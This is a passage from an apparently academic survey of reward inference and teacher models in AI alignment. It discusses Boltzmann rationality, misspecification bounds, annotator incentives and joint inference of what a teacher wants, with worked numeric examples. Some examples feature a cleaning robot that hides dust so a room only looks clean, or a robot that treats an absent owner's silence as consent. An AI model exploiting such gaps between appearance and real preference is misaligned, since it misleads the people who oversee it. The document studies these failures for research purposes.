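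This definition makes the teacher the judge of what is relevant, but they can judge a fact only after learning it. Facts can also matter in combination. The teacher may not care that there is dust under the rug, or that a guest is bringing a baby who crawls, yet care a great deal about the two together. Read literally, the definition applies to each fact separately, so it could leave out both. Considering facts in combination would solve this in principle, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

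Most of these possibilities make no difference to a working robot because it has no way to test them. Cederborg and Oudeyer expect that a few will be testable and will imply different actions, and those are worth considering.

### Getting closer to an informed verdict

Since researchers can't determine a teacher's informed preferences, they need substitutes. One is to give the teacher some more information and ask again. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention a teacher who is delighted with a clean apartment but doesn't know that the noise disturbed the neighbours. An experimenter can tell the teacher about the noise and ask whether they still approve. If they change their mind, their first verdict was a poor guide to their informed preferences. If they still approve, the verdict has been tested only against a fact the experimenter thought of.

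Success is also easier to see in some tasks than in others. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest judging a planned experiment by how visible the learner's success is likely to be. A teacher who can see all of a short task makes a more informed judgment than one who inspects the result of a long task.

A learner can act so that the teacher's feedback helps distinguish between the two teacher models. The cleaning robot can do this by waiting until the teacher is watching and then sweeping the dust under the rug. Suppose a teacher who wants a clean room would press minus 90 per cent of the time on seeing this, and one who only wants the room to look clean would do so 10 per cent of the time. The probability that the teacher wants a clean room, still 50 per cent after a hundred unwatched cleanings, would then rise to 90 per cent after a single minus.

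The test does little harm if the teacher objects, since they can have the robot clean the room properly straight away. If they approve, the robot can stop spending 2 more than necessary on every cleaning. But the teacher learns only about the dust from the test. If the robot's motor is keeping the neighbours awake, a teacher who watches the whole cleaning may still approve, even though they would object if they knew about the neighbours.

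## How much harm does a wrong teacher model do?

A person drinks tea from a china cup 70 per cent of the time and from a mug otherwise. A household robot that assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher can calculate how much more the person values the cup:

difference in reward = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β = 0.85 / β

If the robot assumes β is 1, the cup is worth 0.85 more than the mug. If it assumes β is 5, the cup is worth only 0.17 more, because such a reliable chooser would hardly ever use the mug if the difference were large. Suppose the robot has to wash the cup by hand, which reduces the value of setting it out by 0.5 on the same scale. The robot should set out the cup if β is below about 1.7 and the mug if β is higher.

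| True β | β the robot assumes | What it sets out | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Cup | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | Mug | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | Cup | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | Mug | 0 |

If washing cost nothing, the wrong β would do no harm here, because dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The mistake matters when the learner weighs the inferred reward against something it measures separately. Developers of language models, for example, weigh the reward against a penalty for straying from the base policy. If they assume too low a β, the inferred rewards are too large, which has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

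A wrong β can also cause errors when a robot combines several people's preferences. Suppose one housemate has a β of 1 and chooses tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time, while another has a β of 5 and chooses coffee 80 per cent of the time. Tea is worth 0.85 more than coffee to the first, and coffee is worth only 0.28 more than tea to the second, so tea is better for the two together. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for both makes coffee, because it attributes the second person's consistency to a stronger preference and estimates that coffee is worth 1.39 more to them.

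A wrong β also makes a learner overconfident or underconfident. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and the robot has seen the person choose once. It can act on that choice, or ask which option is better, which reduces its reward by 0.1. If the person's β is 1 but the robot assumes 5, it doesn't ask, and gets 0.73 on average instead of 0.90. If the person's β is 5 but the robot assumes 1, it asks, and gets 0.90 instead of 0.99. Overestimating β does more harm here because asking reduces the reward by so little. If asking reduced it by 0.2, underestimating β would do more harm.

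Designers can estimate β or similar quantities, instead of guessing them, by observing people in tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several groups that have done this, including Ghosal and colleagues in 2023.

### When a small error stays small

A person can differ from a teacher model in many ways besides β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Their learner infers the reward by maximum likelihood.

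Here, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the model's error. It is the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by its probability under the model, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the teacher takes them. The divergence is 0 if the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the tea drinker uses the cup 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.02.

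Hong and colleagues' first result applies when actions are quantities, such as the position of a dimmer switch. They prove that, for any teacher model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible teacher who differs from the model as little as we like in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This happens even though every recorded action is the one that this teacher was most likely to take.

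A nearly accurate teacher model can still lead the learner to the wrong conclusion if the teacher departs from it exactly where the data are. Suppose someone likes dim light and sets the dimmer almost as the model predicts. The exception is a sliver at full brightness, a trillionth of the dimmer's range, where they are a billion times more likely to stop than the model predicts. They still stop there less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the only recorded setting falls in that sliver, the learner concludes that they love bright light.

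Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher contrived. Their second result gives conditions under which the error stays within a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the teacher meets. One condition is that a single reward fits the teacher's behaviour best. The other, called strong log-concavity, applies to both the real teacher and the model. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the unknown number in the reward, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable must never make them more likely to choose vanilla.

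Even simple navigation can break this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up from the centre is best if the unknown number is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even when the condition holds, c can be so small that the limit is of little use. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 and two options whose rewards differ by up to 3, c is about 0.045. A divergence of 0.02 then allows an error of about 0.9 in the difference between the rewards.

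Hong and colleagues' inequality shows that a better model of the teacher lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The error itself may still rise, so the inequality doesn't prove their conclusion that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Milli and Dragan's coffee example showed how the error can rise when one mistake cancels another.

Another formula bounds the divergence for teachers who are more short-sighted than the model assumes, but the bound is too loose to help in the paper's own test grids. For a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and a teacher who uses 0.9, it allows a divergence of more than a thousand, although the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4. The evidence for optimism therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

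The first of these used three grids of 32 squares, where moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The goal was worth 3, a waypoint was worth 1, and lava trapped anyone who stepped in it. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated teachers underestimated the risk of going astray, and others were so short-sighted that they settled for the waypoint. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

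Hong and colleagues found the same in a game called Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded actions. Some of the teachers were simulated pilots that misjudged the engines or had not finished training. Ten people also played a version of the game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to copy all ten people and treated it as the true teacher. They then changed the learner's teacher model step by step from a near-perfect pilot into this copy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more like the copy.

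These tests are encouraging but narrow. In every task, the learner had to find only one number. Mixing in the correct answer also improves every part of a model at once, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave in place a second bias that the first had been cancelling out.

### Which mistakes leave the teacher's ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a learner would conclude from unlimited data. They treat a teacher model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The real teacher follows another function, g. If R* is the true reward function, the learner looks for a reward function R that satisfies

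f(R) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust* to the error if every solution R is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f would give the right answer for a teacher who really followed it, that f can produce any behaviour that g can, and that f and g differ.

Two reward functions are weakly equivalent if the same policies are best under both, and strongly equivalent if all policies rank in the same order under both. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in three common teacher models still let the learner infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. One of the models assumes that the teacher maximises the reward plus α times a bonus for keeping their choices random.

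| Teacher model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | A set with no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann formula is therefore a much safer default than perfect rationality. A designer who cares only about the best policy needs people to do the best thing more often than anything else, but doesn't need their mistakes to follow the formula. The candy-eater doesn't meet even this condition if candy is their most frequent choice and they would regret it on reflection.

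A learner that gets only the best policy right can still choose badly if that policy becomes unavailable, as when the robot in Gleave and colleagues' example could no longer reach the favourite destination. Suppose three routes to work are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and someone takes them on 50, 25 and 25 per cent of mornings. The learner takes the best route but infers that the other two are equally good, so it has no basis for choosing between them if the best route closes.

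A wrong β is harmless even by the strong standard, but this result of Skalse and Abate's covers only the order of policies under the inferred reward itself. It doesn't contradict the tea example, where the robot weighed the inferred reward against the effort of washing up, which it hadn't inferred from the teacher. The result holds even when β varies with the reward function, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that the same is true of α.

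### A discount factor that is almost right

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what the teacher's actions lead to. Even a nearly correct discount factor may not give a similar ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In 2022, they had assumed that it would.

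A STARC distance measures the error in the inferred reward. It is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies alike and 1 for those that rank them in exactly opposite order. A teacher model is ε-robust if the inferred reward can never be further than ε from the true one. If the model is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how actions change the world, it is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

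An invented case shows where the trouble comes from. A person sits at a table and doesn't go into the kitchen. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and finds that a reward of 1 for each step at the table explains this. It could also add the following without changing the fit:

- 910 for going into the kitchen
- −90 for each further step spent there
- −1,000 for coming back

These additions are potential shaping, and they cancel out exactly at a discount factor of 0.91. An agent that goes into the kitchen and stays there earns 910 at first, then loses a total of 910 over the later steps.

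If the person's discount factor is really 0.9, the later losses add up to only 810. Moving to the kitchen for good is then worth 100, compared with 10 for staying at the table. A learner that settled on the longer list of rewards and then planned with the correct discount factor would go to the kitchen and stay there.

A learner that prefers simple explanations would not choose this list. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For instance, if only one kind of move carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the designer must be sure that the true reward function is still among those allowed.

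This accounts for most of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who found that a short-sighted teacher did only moderate harm. Their learner had to estimate only one number in the reward, so it could not add bonuses for entering kitchens. They also assumed that one reward fits best, which rules out such alternatives. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and that the squared difference is a poor measure of how far apart two reward functions are.

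A slightly wrong teacher model therefore seems a modest risk when the designer already knows the form of the reward. A chatbot's reward model is a large network with far more parameters to learn than one number, so the Lunar Lander results are only weak evidence that the risk is modest there too.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1 per cent of the time, but the learner records 49.9 per cent. The learner then infers the opposite preference, at the greatest possible STARC distance from the truth. With β at 1, the options differ by only 0.004 in reward, so picking the wrong one loses almost no reward. The reversal would matter if the learner searched for new options with far more of whatever distinguishes B from A. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make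 the numbers large without strengthening the preference.

### Options the teacher didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the teacher had. Suppose the train is worth 1 to a commuter, the bus 0.5 and walking 0, and β is 5. While the railway is closed, the commuter takes the bus on 92 per cent of days and walks on the rest. A learner that assumes the trains are running observes that the commuter never takes one. However low its estimate of the train's value, lowering it further improves the fit to these choices. When the line reopens, the learner will avoid the train, even though it is the commuter's favourite way to travel.

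The reverse mistake does less harm. If the trains are running but the learner's model omits them, the learner has to ignore the days on which the commuter took one. The remaining days still show the bus and walking in the right proportion, because in the Boltzmann formula the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on any other option. The learner misses the train, which is the best option, but its values for the bus and walking are correct.

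*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind, and Skalse and Abate cite it for the finding that such errors sometimes have catastrophic results. The robot that takes its owner's silence as consent when the owner is out of the room makes the same mistake, because it assumes the owner could have switched it off and chose not to.

Listing nearly identical options separately also misleads the learner. Suppose a person is equally happy to walk round a table on the left or the right, and does each half the time. The learner's program lists nine slightly different paths on the left and one on the right. If all ten were equally good, the formula would predict that the person goes left 90 per cent of the time. To fit the even split, the learner infers that the right-hand path is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than each left-hand path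 when β is 1. With 99 paths on the left, the difference would be about 4.6.

This preference comes entirely from how finely the program divides up the room. Counting all the left-hand paths as one option removes the preference, but the designer then has to decide which paths are similar enough to count as one.

### What a biased teacher can reveal

A learner can sometimes learn more from a teacher who makes mistakes than from a perfectly rational one. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational teacher makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so a learner that knows β can infer the size of the difference from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

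In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated teachers with various biases. When the learner knew the type and degree of the bias, irrationality sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. According to Hong and colleagues, the learner could do better with a biased teacher than with an optimal one when it knew the bias.

Chan and colleagues then had the learner make the usual assumption that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, with β set to 10. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation, this wrong assumption did far more harm than the teacher's biases had done when the learner knew about them.

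One of their examples is a grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. The teacher looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward, and goes to it. A learner that assumes the teacher saw both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. If the top reward is in fact much larger, the learner will pass it up for the smaller one.

This suggests that designers should focus more on identifying their teachers' biases than on finding unbiased teachers. However, the simulated learner had exact information about the type and degree of each bias, which nobody has for a real person.

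Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known, so they don't have to write down a teacher model. The network came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. But the method requires new teachers to behave like those in the training data. The choice of training data is therefore an assumption about the teacher, and it can be wrong too. A network trained on far-sighted people would presumably misread the teacher who looks four steps ahead, much as the Boltzmann learner did.

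### Annotators who don't look closely

The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for how carefully people read the answers they compare. Suppose people who read both answers prefer the better one 80 per cent of the time, and people who don't read them choose at random. If everyone reads, the inferred difference in reward is 1.39. If only half do, the better answer wins 65 per cent of the time, and the inferred difference falls to 0.62.

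If people are equally careless about all answers, the effect is much like that of a low β. Carelessness does more damage when it affects only some answers, such as long ones, because the reward model then learns that quality matters less in a long answer than in a short one.

Annotators have another easy way out when an AI system suggests the answer and they only have to check it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model how much effort a paid annotator will make. In their simplest version, an annotator who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the system's errors, and the effort costs them e²/2. If the system is wrong with probability p and each correct answer earns a payment R, the annotator does best by choosing

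e = R × p

An effort of 0.8 therefore requires a payment of 8 per answer if the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 80 if it is wrong 1 per cent. Annotators gain less by checking a better system. Yin and colleagues prove that if payment is based only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining any given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. If 10 per cent of the tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 8, the annotator's optimal effort is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, however good the system is. In tests with simulated annotators, the method matched the precision of competing methods but cost roughly 80 per cent less on an opinion survey and 70 per cent less on protein data.

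Yin and colleagues also tested what happens when their model of the annotators is wrong. They designed the payments as before, but had the simulated annotators put in only 25 to 75 per cent of the predicted effort. The method still gave narrower confidence intervals than methods that ignored incentives. When annotators could partly recognise the planted errors, it did somewhat worse but still outperformed the other methods. Annotators who could recognise every planted error in advance would have no reason to check anything else.

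Yin and colleagues conclude that even an imperfect model of incentives is better than none. The narrower intervals only partly support this, because a narrow interval can still miss the true value. Their method scales up the number of corrections people make to account for the errors they miss. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the designer expects annotators to catch 80 per cent of these errors, but they catch only 40 per cent. The annotators then correct 4 per cent of all cases. The designer divides this by 0.8 and concludes that the system is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases.

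## Can a learner correct its own model of the teacher?

The designer who expected annotators to catch 80 per cent of the errors could have found out that they caught only 40 per cent, because the designer had planted the errors and could count how many the annotators caught. A learner can check its teacher model in a similar way when it knows what the teacher wants. Usually it doesn't, so it has to use the same evidence to work out both what the teacher wants and how the teacher gives signals.

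### Two unknowns and one button

Suppose a person wants a robot to go one particular way at a junction, either left or right, and responds to each attempt with a plus or a minus. The person might be a judge, who presses plus with probability 0.9 after a correct move and 0.1 after a wrong one. Or they might be an encourager, who presses plus with probability 0.5 after a correct move and 0.8 after a wrong one, because they want to encourage the robot when it fails. The robot goes left and gets a plus.

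Cederborg and Oudeyer have the learner give a probability to every combination of a want and a teacher model, and update them all together:

P(want and model | signal) is proportional to P(want) × P(model) × P(signal | want and model)

The table shows the result for two starting points. In one, the robot begins with even odds on both questions. In the other, a demonstration has already raised the probability that the person wants left to 90 per cent.

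| Combination | Chance of a plus for going left | After the plus, from even odds | After the plus, with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants left, judge | 0.9 | 39% | 60% |
| Wants left, encourager | 0.5 | 22% | 33% |
| Wants right, judge | 0.1 | 4% | 1% |
| Wants right, encourager | 0.8 | 35% | 6% |

Without the demonstration, a plus raises the probability of "wants left" from 50 to 61 per cent (39 + 22) and lowers that of "judge" from 50 to 43, because encouragers press plus more often overall. With the demonstration, the same plus raises "judge" from 50 to 61 per cent. The robot was already fairly sure that left was correct, so from the plus it learns mostly about how the person uses the button. The demonstration has helped it interpret the button, and it can apply what it has learned to tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

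Cederborg and Oudeyer compare this to working out what an unseen object is like from descriptions in several half-understood languages. If enough of the descriptions overlap, the learner can form a good idea of the object, then use that idea to understand each language better.

Errors can spread in the same way. Suppose the demonstration was misleading, and the person is a judge who wants the robot to go right. The robot goes left and correctly gets a minus. Because it is confident that the person wants left, it lowers the probability of "judge" to 28 per cent and attributes the minus to an encourager's habits. The robot needs four minuses in a row before it considers right more likely than left. It recovers only because the true combination was among those it considered from the start.

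The robot also has to remember all four probabilities, not just the totals. If it starts from even odds, then after the first plus, left is 90 per cent likely if the person is a judge but 38 per cent likely if they are an encourager. Anything the robot later learns about the person's habits therefore changes what that plus implies about left.

### Seven steps to a real person

Cederborg and Oudeyer move from an ideal teacher to a real one in seven steps, and the junction is part of the second. In their notation, the function u* describes what the teacher wants, and the process Ω turns u* into signals.

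| Step | What holds from this step on | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner knows Ω and how likely each possible u* is. It studies a fixed record, and both sides see everything. | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The learner knows only how likely each possible Ω is. | A known meaning for each signal |
| 3 | The learner chooses its own actions. | A ready-made record, and a teacher who stays whatever the learner does |
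| 4 | The teacher no longer sees everything. | The direct link between a signal and what really happened |
| 5 | The learner no longer sees everything either. | Certainty about what the teacher was responding to |
| 6 | The learner no longer knows how likely each possible Ω is. | The guarantee that its starting odds are right |
| 7 | The teacher has no u* in their head. | Any number that measures success |

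In the first five steps, probability theory defines a best policy for any record, though usually nobody could compute it. The fourth step changes the theory little but the practice a great deal, because the learner now has to estimate what the teacher saw, for instance from a camera image that shows where the teacher is looking, and arrange for the teacher to see more.

At the sixth step, the learner has to supply its own starting odds. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that records from many teachers could help, because the learner could estimate how common each kind of teacher is while working out which kind it has. But the odds may still be wrong, and then the policy the learner calculates to be best may not be. The seventh step also removes the number that would have measured how much worse that policy is, which leaves the teacher's informed preferences as the standard.

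### When there are too many combinations

A thousand possibilities for what the teacher wants and a thousand teacher models make a million combinations, so Cederborg and Oudeyer sketch an approximation. The learner treats its current guesses about what the teacher wants as correct and uses them to improve its teacher models, then treats those models as correct and uses them to improve its guesses, and repeats. They borrow the idea from expectation maximisation, a standard method for sorting data points into groups when neither the groups nor their members are known.

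On each side the learner keeps a small set of candidates. It drops those that predict new signals badly or have become near-copies of others, adjusts the rest, and adds new ones that fit the record. In a teacher model, for example, it might adjust the number of past actions with which the teacher compares the latest one. Cederborg and Oudeyer also describe a cruder method, which is still better than a model that never changes. After each signal, the learner gives a gold star to the model that predicted it best, and it uses the model with the most stars.

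The junction example shows how alternation can go wrong. Suppose the robot keeps only its best guess about what the person wants and its best guess about what kind of teacher they are. If it starts by assuming a judge, it treats a plus for going left as evidence that the person wants left, which in turn supports the assumption of a judge. If it starts by assuming an encourager, it treats the same plus as evidence that the person wants right, which supports the assumption of an encourager. In both cases the two guesses support each other, so the robot's conclusion depends on its first assumption. Keeping several candidates reduces this risk, but Cederborg and Oudeyer offer their algorithms as illustrations and don't test them.

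They also allow for one person with several habits. The same teacher may press plus to reward progress, press it to comfort a robot that has failed repeatedly, and press minus as hard as possible when the robot breaks a window. The learner has to estimate which habit produced each press, perhaps with help from the teacher's face or tone of voice. It can ignore presses that were probably meant as comfort, which is better than counting them as signs of success.

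### Actions that test a teacher model

After its first plus, the robot at the junction has two leading explanations. The teacher may be a judge who wants it to go left or an encourager who wants it to go right. The robot can choose its next move to tell them apart.

| Next move | If it gets a plus | If it gets a minus |
|---|---|---|
| Left again | Left 62%, judge 48% | Left 58%, judge 31% |
| Right | Left 50%, judge 18% | Left 69%, judge 62% |

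Going left again hardly changes the robot's estimate of what the person wants, because a plus is likely under both explanations (with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8). Going right is much more informative, because the probabilities of a plus are then 0.1 and 0.5. If the person is a judge who wants left, each try of right provides about ten times as much evidence against the rival explanation as another try of left, measured by the average change in the log odds.

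If the person pressed plus for both moves, the robot could not tell which one they want, but it would be fairly sure that they are an encourager. That is still useful, because it changes how the robot should interpret the next press.

The drawback is that going right is probably a mistake. Cederborg and Oudeyer set this drawback aside in their third step by judging only the policy the learner ends up with. Even then, the learner cannot feasibly calculate the most useful action exactly, since it would have to consider everything the teacher might want, every teacher model and every possible response. Shortcuts can fail too. A learner that looks for whatever surprises it most could spend its time watching static on a television, and one that tries to learn as much as possible about u* may study differences that would never change what it does.

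An easier test is for the robot to make a deliberate mistake on a task it already knows. A judge would give a plus only 10 per cent of the time and an encourager 80 per cent of the time, so if the robot starts out considering the two equally likely, a single minus raises the probability that the teacher is a judge to 82 per cent. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's version, the learner fails at a known task, notices that praise for failures comes in a particular tone of voice, and checks the pattern in an unrelated setting. It can then discount praise in that tone when it learns something new.

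A learner can also re-examine a teacher's past evaluations. Suppose 90 per cent of them are right, and the rest are wrong because something blocked the teacher's view. That is accurate enough for the learner to master the task. It can then identify the wrong evaluations, find out what they have in common, and give less weight to evaluations from a teacher whose view is blocked.

### Signals that nobody has explained

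Some researchers have built learners that start without knowing what the teacher's signals mean. In a 2011 experiment by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, the teacher used phrases such as "go left" and "bad robot". The learner worked out the task and the meanings of unfamiliar phrases at the same time, but it had to know some of the phrases from the start.

Normally an expert defines the user's signals in advance, or the user first goes through a calibration session in which the machine is given the meaning of each signal. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) try to do without either, so that people can start using a device straight away, including one that they control with brain signals.

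The solution is to favour the goal that gives each of the teacher's signals a consistent meaning. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with five places, numbered 1 to 5, and a person wants it to stop at either 2 or 5. The person comments on each move with one of two sounds the robot doesn't know. The robot hears "ba" when it moves from 1 to 2, and again when it later moves from 3 to 4. If the goal is 5, both moves were correct and "ba" can mean yes. If the goal is 2, the first move was correct and the second was wrong, so "ba" would have to mean both yes and no. The robot should therefore favour 5, and in doing so it also learns that "ba" means yes.

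To reason this way, the robot needs a list of possible goals, must know that each sound is feedback on its last move, and must assume that a sound keeps its meaning. It also has to make moves that help tell the goals apart. If it had only gone back and forth between 3 and 4, every move that was correct for one goal would have been wrong for the other, so either goal would have fitted the sounds, with their meanings swapped.

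*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) considers instructions instead of comments. A robot learning to get through a maze can detect the teacher's pointing gestures but isn't told which action each one refers to. It also learns from a reward function, a person's feedback or both. Suppose it learns from rewards that left is best at a junction where the teacher made a certain gesture. It can then interpret the gesture as "left" and follow it at a junction it has never seen. This works only if the robot interprets the rewards or feedback correctly and each gesture indicates what to do at that moment.

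### Teachers who are ignorant or inconsistent

The learner can also treat a teacher's weaknesses as something to infer. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in 2015 and 2016 for teachers with false beliefs, limited planning or hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones:

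present value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Their best-known example involves a donut shop. In a version with invented numbers, someone sets out for a vegetarian café five minutes away and passes a donut shop after three minutes. The café is worth 8 to them, a donut is worth 5, and k is 1.

| Where they are | Present value of a donut | Present value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 5 / 4 = 1.25 | 8 / 6 = 1.33 |
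| At the donut shop | 5 / 1 = 5 | 8 / 3 = 2.67 |

A person leaves home intending to go to the café, but goes into the donut shop when they reach it. A learner that assumes a consistent teacher concludes that they wanted a donut all along. A learner that allows for temptation can infer that they preferred the café but gave in when they saw the donut shop, and one that allows for false beliefs can infer that they may have thought the café was closed.

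Other behaviour can help the learner choose between explanations. If the person sometimes takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, a consistent preference for donuts explains the detour poorly. Someone who knows they would be tempted by the donuts has a good reason to take it.

This approach could correctly infer the preferences of some candy-eaters, which a Boltzmann-rational model always gets wrong. But researchers have to list the possible weaknesses beforehand, and a learner can't discover one that isn't on the list. They also have to decide which of the person's conflicting preferences counts as what the person wants. The formula treats the 8 and the 5 as the person's real values and the change of mind at the shop door as a lapse, which someone who enjoys being spontaneous might dispute.

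### Learning the biases from examples

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a teacher's biases from data instead of listing them. Behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's reward and their biases, so one of the team's two methods uses examples in which the reward is known. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, a network built to work like a planner learns to predict a teacher's behaviour from a reward function. For a new task, the learner adjusts its estimate of the reward until the network predicts the teacher's observed behaviour. Nobody has extended the method beyond small worlds in which a program can list every situation.

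Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner, as an earlier section mentioned. One part of their network turns a few recordings of a teacher's behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in any given situation. Training minimises the average of

(predicted reward − true reward)²

The best prediction by this measure is the average reward among all the teachers who would behave that way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under standard assumptions, the method therefore does as well as a learner that applied Bayes' rule with the correct teacher model. The behaviour may even consist of gestures. They report that, on simulated robot arm tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

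The junction example shows why new teachers have to resemble those in the training examples. Suppose the training examples contain equal numbers of judges and encouragers, and as many people who want left as right. The network would learn that one plus for going left means a 61 per cent chance that left is correct, without representing encouragers as a type. If 90 per cent of later teachers are encouragers, the chance after the same plus should be 43 per cent, but the network's estimate will still be 61. With more presses from each person, it could learn to distinguish the two types by their patterns of presses.

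### Asking about what the lesson left out

A teacher model can also be right about some parts of a task and wrong about others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup away from a laptop and pays little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that assumes the teacher attended to everything will conclude that the distance to people hardly matters.

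Their robot first sorts the features of the task into three groups. An existing test, based on how much the demonstrations vary, identifies those that the person taught poorly, and a language model identifies those that are probably irrelevant, such as an apple on the table. The robot treats the rest as taught well. It therefore keeps what it has inferred about the laptop, discards what it has inferred about the distance to people, and assumes that the apple has little or no importance. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer, choosing each pair so that it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty most. Since it is now most uncertain about the distance to people, it tends to pick movements that differ in that distance.

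The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. To interpret the answers, it uses a Boltzmann formula with a separate β for each feature. In the exponent, each feature contributes

β × the feature's weight in the reward × how much of the feature the movement contains

A β of zero means that the person ignored the feature when choosing. If an explanation doesn't mention a feature, the robot sets that feature's β to zero.

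In simulation, correcting the robot's beliefs before asking improved on standard methods by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot recover the reward significantly better, and each made the other more effective.

The explanations could mislead the robot if the person doesn't follow them. If, after an explanation about distance from people, the person picks a movement because it keeps coffee off the laptop, the robot will still attribute the choice to distance from people. Simulated people always followed the explanation exactly, so only the user study provides evidence about this risk. The robot also needs a list of features that might matter and a reliable way to tell which ones the person neglected. If nobody listed motor noise, the robot will never ask about it.

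### Can any part of the learner stay fixed?

The robot at the junction can decide that its teacher is an encourager, but it can't question the figure of 0.8 or consider that the teacher may be joking. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that a learner should be able to reconsider assumptions like these too. By normativity he means correct behaviour, in the loose sense of the word "should".

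His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes, the people who correct them are sometimes wrong, and linguists have never managed to state all the rules of grammar. Nearly everyone learns to speak anyway, and some learn to write better than their teachers. Examples, corrections and rules all provide evidence about correct usage, but none defines it.

Demski concludes that a learner can't fully trust any type of feedback. Designers also can't write a perfect loss function, which is the function that training tries to minimize. They can instead have the system learn what people value, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If it learns that as well, they have to specify how it learns to learn. Each step helps, because people can give useful feedback at every level, but it also leaves a new specification that may be wrong.

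Existing methods let a teacher express doubt. With virtual evidence, for example, the teacher says how strongly a piece of feedback should count, and later evidence can outweigh it. But these methods cover only doubt about whether the feedback is true. Demski also wants the system to revise its view of what the feedback means. When people call something "weird", they may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. A person's feedback may also be less reliable just before lunch, and the system should be able to learn this.

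He lists nine requirements and tests his own proposal against them. The proposal builds on the quantilizer, a program that optimises only mildly. A quantilizer might take the plans that a careful person could propose, rank them by a value function, and pick one at random from the top 10 per cent. If one in a thousand of the original plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in a hundred, however bad the value function is.

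Demski's system also learns the value function, the source of safe plans and the cut-off. Each candidate is a bundle that contains an output and a version of each of these three parts. The system draws three bundles, takes a different one of these three parts from each, and uses them to select a new bundle. It repeats this until the mix of bundles stops changing. A person can give feedback on any part of a bundle, and the system converts that feedback into evidence about which mix to start from.

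| Requirement | What it asks for | Demski's verdict on his proposal |
|---|---|---|
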